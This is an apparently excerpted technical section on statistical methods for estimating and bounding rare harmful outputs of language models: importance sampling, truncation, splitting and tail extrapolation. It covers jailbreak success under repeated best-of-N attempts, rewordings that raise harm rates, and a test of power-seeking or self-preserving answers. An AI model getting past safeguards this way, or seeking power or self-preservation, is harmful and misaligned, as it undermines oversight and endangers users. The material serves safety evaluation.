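- With neither a cap nor a ceiling, don't certify expected harm. Exact counting can still bound how often losses exceed a stated severity.

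## Importance sampling and tail extrapolation for very rare harm

To certify by direct sampling that a harm occurs less than once in a million conversations, an evaluator needs about three million conversations with no cases. Importance sampling and extrapolation need far fewer. Importance sampling makes the harm more common in the sample, then corrects the estimate for that change. Extrapolation measures harm where it is common enough to observe and extends the trend to conditions where it is too rare to observe. Both can give useful estimates, but an upper confidence bound also has to allow for harmful outputs that the altered sample or the fitted trend missed.

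### How reweighting works

Let p(x) be the probability that the system under test, the *target*, produces output x, and let L(x) be the loss. Suppose the evaluator samples from another system, the *proposal*, which produces x with probability q(x). The expected harm of the target is then

E_p[L] = Σ p(x)L(x) = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × L(x) = E_q[wL],

where w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the *weight* of the output. The evaluator multiplies each loss by its weight and averages the results. The average has the right mean as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the target can.

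For example, suppose a target produces a harmful output with probability 1/20,000 and the proposal does so half the time. A harmful output then has a weight of 1/10,000. Among 10,000 outputs from the proposal, about 5,000 are harmful, and the weighted average is 5,000 × (1/10,000)/10,000, or 1/20,000. The typical error is about 1% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need 200 million outputs to be as accurate.

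In the audit example, suppose the proposal produces the extreme loss half the time and makes everything else half as likely. After weighting, an extreme loss of 1,000 counts as 0.1 and a routine loss of 1 counts as 2. The mean is still 0.07, but the standard deviation falls from 7.07 to 0.2. If the evaluator knows that no weighted loss can exceed 2, Maurer and Pontil's bound on a typical sample of 10,000 conversations is about 0.077, compared with 0.88 under direct sampling.

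### When the weights have a heavy tail

The proposal in these examples makes every harmful output more common. A real proposal may produce one kind of harm often and another rarely. Suppose half of the target's harmful outputs are blunt and half are subtle, so each kind has a probability of 1/40,000. If the proposal produces blunt ones half the time but subtle ones only once in a million outputs, a subtle output has a weight of 25, which is 500,000 times the weight of a blunt one.

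About 99% of samples of 10,000 outputs contain no subtle harm. The weighted average loss in these samples is about 1/40,000, half the true harm rate. The weighted losses vary so little that the normal approximation's upper bound is only about 2% above the average, and its coverage is 1%. With 10,000 outputs drawn directly from the target, its coverage would be 39%. The bound fails for the same reason as before, except that the rare large value is now a weight instead of a loss.

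Checking that the weights of all the outputs average about 1, a common test of importance sampling, is unlikely to reveal that the subtle outputs were missed. Missing them lowers the expected average by 0.0025%, while chance alone moves it by about 1%.

*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) points out that importance weights can have a heavy tail even when the target and proposal distributions are both normal. If the two have the same mean and the target has the larger variance, the tail index of the weights is 1 minus the ratio of the proposal's variance to the target's. The weights have infinite variance when the target's variance is at least twice the proposal's. The paper rejects Student's t for this setting because the evaluator has to estimate the variance from the same weighted sample. It instead uses a variant of Chebyshev's inequality, which requires the weights to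 have a finite second moment.

Long outputs make this worse. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight of an answer is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the token weights were independent and each had a second moment of 1.05, the weight of a 500-token answer would have a second moment of about 40 billion.

### Estimates for five language models

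Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied importance sampling to language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They tested five open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. For each request, they estimated the probability that an automatic judge would rate a random response harmful.

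They first drew 10,000 responses from every model to every request, to use as a reference. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response, but 74% harmfully at least once in 10,000 random responses. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

They then drew 1,000 responses per request from a less safe version of each model and weighted them. The estimates mostly agreed with the reference, and across their experiments the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

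The comparison leaves out requests for which the reference sample contained no harmful response. These make up 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and are the cases where importance sampling would be most useful. The reference is also imprecise for the rarest harm it can detect. One harmful response in 10,000 gives a two-sided 95% interval from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of five and still fall inside the interval. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which no direct sample could check.

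Angell and colleagues give estimates, not upper confidence bounds. Their estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but nearly every single estimate can still be too low, as with the subtle outputs above. To limit the weights, they mix some of the target's probabilities into the proposal's at each token. The proposal can then produce every output the target can, but the cap on the weights is too high to be useful. With equal shares, a token's weight can be as high as 2, so the weight of a 100-token answer can be as high as 2¹⁰⁰. Sampling can also switch from the proposal to the target after the opening tokens, which gives all later tokens a weight of 1. If it switches after ten tokens, the largest possible weight is about 1,000.

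Even perfect estimates for the tested requests wouldn't bound the harm from all requests. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from 1.3 in ten million to 28%. An evaluator who wants the average over all users still needs many independent prompts, however accurately importance sampling measures each one.

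### Why truncation is safe for rewards but not for harm

Researchers in reinforcement learning encountered heavy-tailed weights earlier, in *off-policy evaluation*. This method uses records of how one *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, performed to estimate how a new policy would perform before it is used. Each record gets a weight equal to the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one.

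In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) computed lower confidence bounds on a new policy's average reward using data from another policy. In one test, a simulated car had at most 20 steps to climb a hill, and each attempt earned a reward between 0 and 1. Over 100,000 attempts, the weighted reward averaged 0.191 and reached a maximum of about 316. Its largest possible value was over a billion, because the two policies' probabilities could differ by a factor of about three at every step. Using that value as the upper limit, Maurer and Pontil's inequality gave a lower bound of about −130,000, and Hoeffding's gave −5.8 million.

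Thomas and colleagues solved the problem by replacing every weighted reward above a threshold c with c, then applying Maurer and Pontil's inequality with c as the cap. This truncation can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. They chose c using 5% of the data and computed the bound from the rest. The best threshold was about 100, and the lower bound was 0.154.

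Truncating the weights is unsafe for an upper bound on harm. In the example with subtle outputs, truncating them at 1 gives a mean of about half the true harm rate, so a valid upper bound on the truncated mean could be well below the true rate.

The two problems also differ when the old policy never takes an action that the new one might. The records then contain no rewards for that action, so the weighted average underestimates the new policy's reward on average. The lower bound on reward remains valid, as Thomas and colleagues note. If a proposal never produces some kind of harmful output, the estimate of harm is likewise too low, but an upper bound on harm then loses its guarantee.

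For a 0/1 loss, an evaluator can use truncation safely by bounding the probability of a harmless output. The harm rate is 1 minus this probability, so the evaluator computes a lower bound on it from truncated weights and subtracts that bound from 1. This counts any probability the weighted sample misses as harmful, so missing outputs and truncation can only raise the upper bound on harm. But that bound then depends on how precisely the sample measures the probability of harmless outputs. With the proposal that is harmful half the time, 10,000 outputs give an upper bound of about 3%, compared with 0.03% from direct sampling that finds no harmful output.

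Later work on off-policy evaluation improved parts of the method but kept its main difficulties. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, give upper and lower bounds with guaranteed coverage for the variance of a new policy's rewards, but warn that the variance of their estimator grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the exact 2015 method as needing too much data for fields such as robotics and uses the bootstrap instead, which gives only approximate bounds. The rewards can also have heavy tails. *Robust Offline Reinforcement learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) found that most existing off-policy methods can't handle this, and that the resulting confidence intervals could be unreasonably wide.

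### What a valid bound from weighted samples needs

An evaluator can apply any bound from the earlier sections to weighted losses if they satisfy that bound's assumption. If no harmful output has a weight above W and no loss exceeds B, weighted losses never exceed WB, so the evaluator can use Gaffke's bound or betting with WB as the cap. In the first example, W is 1/10,000, so the cap falls from B to B/10,000 and the bound is far tighter. But the evaluator has to show that the proposal makes every kind of harmful output at least 10,000 times as likely as the target does, including kinds that nobody has seen.

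A ceiling on the second moment of the weighted losses also gives a valid upper bound. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) uses the same inequality for non-negative variables as Maurer's bound to show that a sum of weights is rarely far too low. In the example with subtle outputs, the second moment is about 0.0006. With that as the ceiling, 10,000 outputs usually give an upper bound of 0.064% on the harm rate, which is twice the bound from a direct sample of the same size with no harmful outputs.

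An evaluator who knows nothing about the weights can cap them at 1/a by drawing a share a of the outputs from the target itself. But a harm that the proposal never produces can appear only among the target's own outputs, so n outputs in total can't bound its rate below about 3/(an). Direct sampling already achieves a bound of 3/n. Importance sampling therefore lowers a valid bound only if the evaluator knows something about the harmful outputs that can't be learned from the sample.

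### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

Engineers often estimate the probability of a rare failure by way of milder events that come before it. If F₁, F₂, …, F_m are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_m given F_{m−1}).

Three conditional probabilities of 10% multiply to 1 in 1,000, and each is easy to estimate from a few hundred samples.

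Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this idea in a method called RARETRAP. It needs only the model's responses, so it also works on commercial models. They studied two failures that waste computing power, namely responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Their procedure has four steps:

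1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure how severe each response is.
2. Set a threshold that the most severe tenth of the responses exceed, and keep their prompts.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, keeping a change only if the response still exceeds the threshold, until there are again 1,000 samples.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until a tenth or more of the samples reach the target severity, then multiply the shares together.

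For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the thresholds for response length were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Of the final samples, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. This took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of direct samples would contain about one such response.

These probabilities refer to artificial prompts rather than ordinary use. RARETRAP creates the prompts by turning random numbers into sequences of 40 tokens, with the help of a small second model called the surrogate. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them. A different surrogate produces different prompts and can change the estimates greatly. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of an overlong response was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% with a small Qwen model. Eshra and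 colleagues therefore call the probabilities controlled reference measures, which are useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

In each of four settings, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The paper doesn't claim accuracy for much smaller probabilities, and it warns that ties, such as many responses of the same length, can bias the estimate.

Splitting can give a valid bound in principle. If an evaluator fixed the thresholds in advance and drew 1,000 independent samples at each level, exact counting would give an upper bound on each conditional probability. With δ divided equally among the four levels, the product of these bounds for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be about 7 in 10,000, twice the estimate. RARETRAP's samples don't meet these conditions, because each sample is a slightly changed version of an earlier one and the thresholds come from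 the same data.

The method also works best when severe harm develops gradually from milder harm. In the audit example, about one harmful conversation in 400 is extreme, and an evaluator who could sample harmful conversations directly would find extreme ones 50 times as fast. But if extreme losses come from prompts unlike those that cause routine losses, small changes to the routine prompts may never produce them.

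### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict harm at a scale that nobody has tested. They start from the probability p of a harmful response, which varies by query. As users send more queries, the highest p among them is likely to rise.

The method converts each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then assumes that, among the highest scores, the share S of queries above a score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

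log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives −(log n + b)/a, the score that one query in n should exceed. Converting this score back gives a probability.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a harm probability of at least one in a million (10^(−6)), and one query in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10^(−4)). The magnitude of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the forecast harm probability is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

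The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the distribution of the largest of many random values. Under broad conditions, this distribution is one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* type, for which the logarithm of S becomes linear far out in the tail. They support this choice by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and by how well the forecasts work.

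In the main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their versions before safety training. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one harmful sentence instead of judging full responses.

The Gumbel method's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250. The simpler method's forecast was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

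Errors were smaller in two other tests. In one, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was a factor of about 1.5. In the other, they forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of many system prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, but rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test sample made such an answer more likely than not.

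A forecast that is too low 34% of the time is not a 95% upper confidence bound. Jones and colleagues don't present it as one, and leave uncertainty estimates to future work. Confidence intervals would be wide, because a slope fitted to ten points has a standard error of roughly 30%. In the example above, a slope one standard error lower or higher would change the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to about 0.5% or 4%.

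The forecast is valid only if the straight-line assumption holds, even when the standard error for the slope is correct. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that always works. A test with 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing it, and the ten highest scores would then give no sign that it exists. The trick has an 83% chance of appearing at least once in 90,000 deployment queries. Zhou's false positives show that a fitted tail can mislead even with far more than ten points.

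Angell and colleagues forecast the worst query without fitting a tail. To estimate the chance that every future query's harm probability stays below a limit, they take the share of test queries with estimates below that limit and raise it to the power of the number of future queries. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the rest, and their forecasts were accurate. However, they split the rewordings at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same requests. The method also cannot estimate the chance of exceeding a limit above the highest estimate in the test.

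### Extrapolating from repeated attempts

An attacker can send the same harmful request many times and needs only one success. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how many requests would succeed at least once in N attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success probability of a single attempt varies across requests according to a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that never succeed then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). If A(n) is the share that succeed at least once in n attempts, the forecast is

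A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.3, or about 90%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests with three attack methods, two models and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler forecast had an average error of 12.04 points. It assumes that each request keeps the success rate seen in its first 100 attempts, so if all 100 failed, it predicts that every later attempt will fail too.

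SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, by up to 6 points. The paper's confidence interval accounts only for sampling error in α, treating the measured A(n) as exact and the Beta distribution as correct. The choice of distribution matters most for requests with very small success probabilities, and 100 attempts provide little information about those. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that prompt injection can also change the growth law, turning slow polynomial growth in the success rate into exponential growth.

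In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri measure how often harm occurs in versions of a model between a less safe model and the target, then extend the straight-line trend in the logarithm of the rate to the target. They tested the method on requests that the target, Qwen 3 4B, had refused 100 times in a row, and used it to predict which requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. The predictions were better than those from importance sampling and as good as those from direct sampling with up to 30 times as many responses. They tested how well the method ranks requests but did not test the accuracy of its estimated rates, and they note that the straight-line trend may not hold elsewhere.

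### Using a forecast without a guarantee

An estimate without guaranteed coverage can still be a good reason to refuse a certificate. If importance sampling finds a harmful output and the judge is right about it, the harm is real even if the proposal distribution was poor. A forecast far above the limit is worth investigating even if its curve is only roughly right. A forecast below the limit is much weaker evidence, since it could be low only because the sample missed rare harms.

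Forecasts can also help evaluators decide how to test. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between an expensive and a cheap model for writing test queries on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Evaluators can freely use such forecasts to plan a test, as long as they compute the final bound from new data.

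An evaluator can use past errors to turn a forecast into an upper bound. Suppose the evaluator has forecasts and true values for 19 earlier behaviors and records the factor by which each forecast was too low. Multiplying the forecast for a new behavior by the largest of these factors gives a valid 95% upper bound if the new behavior is in effect a random draw from the same group as the other 19, because it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest factor of all. This method replaces the assumption about the tail with one about how similar the behaviors are. That assumption is hard to defend for a new kind of harm, or for a deployment much larger than any in the record. The bound could also be very high, since some of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues must have been wrong by far more than the average factor of 50.
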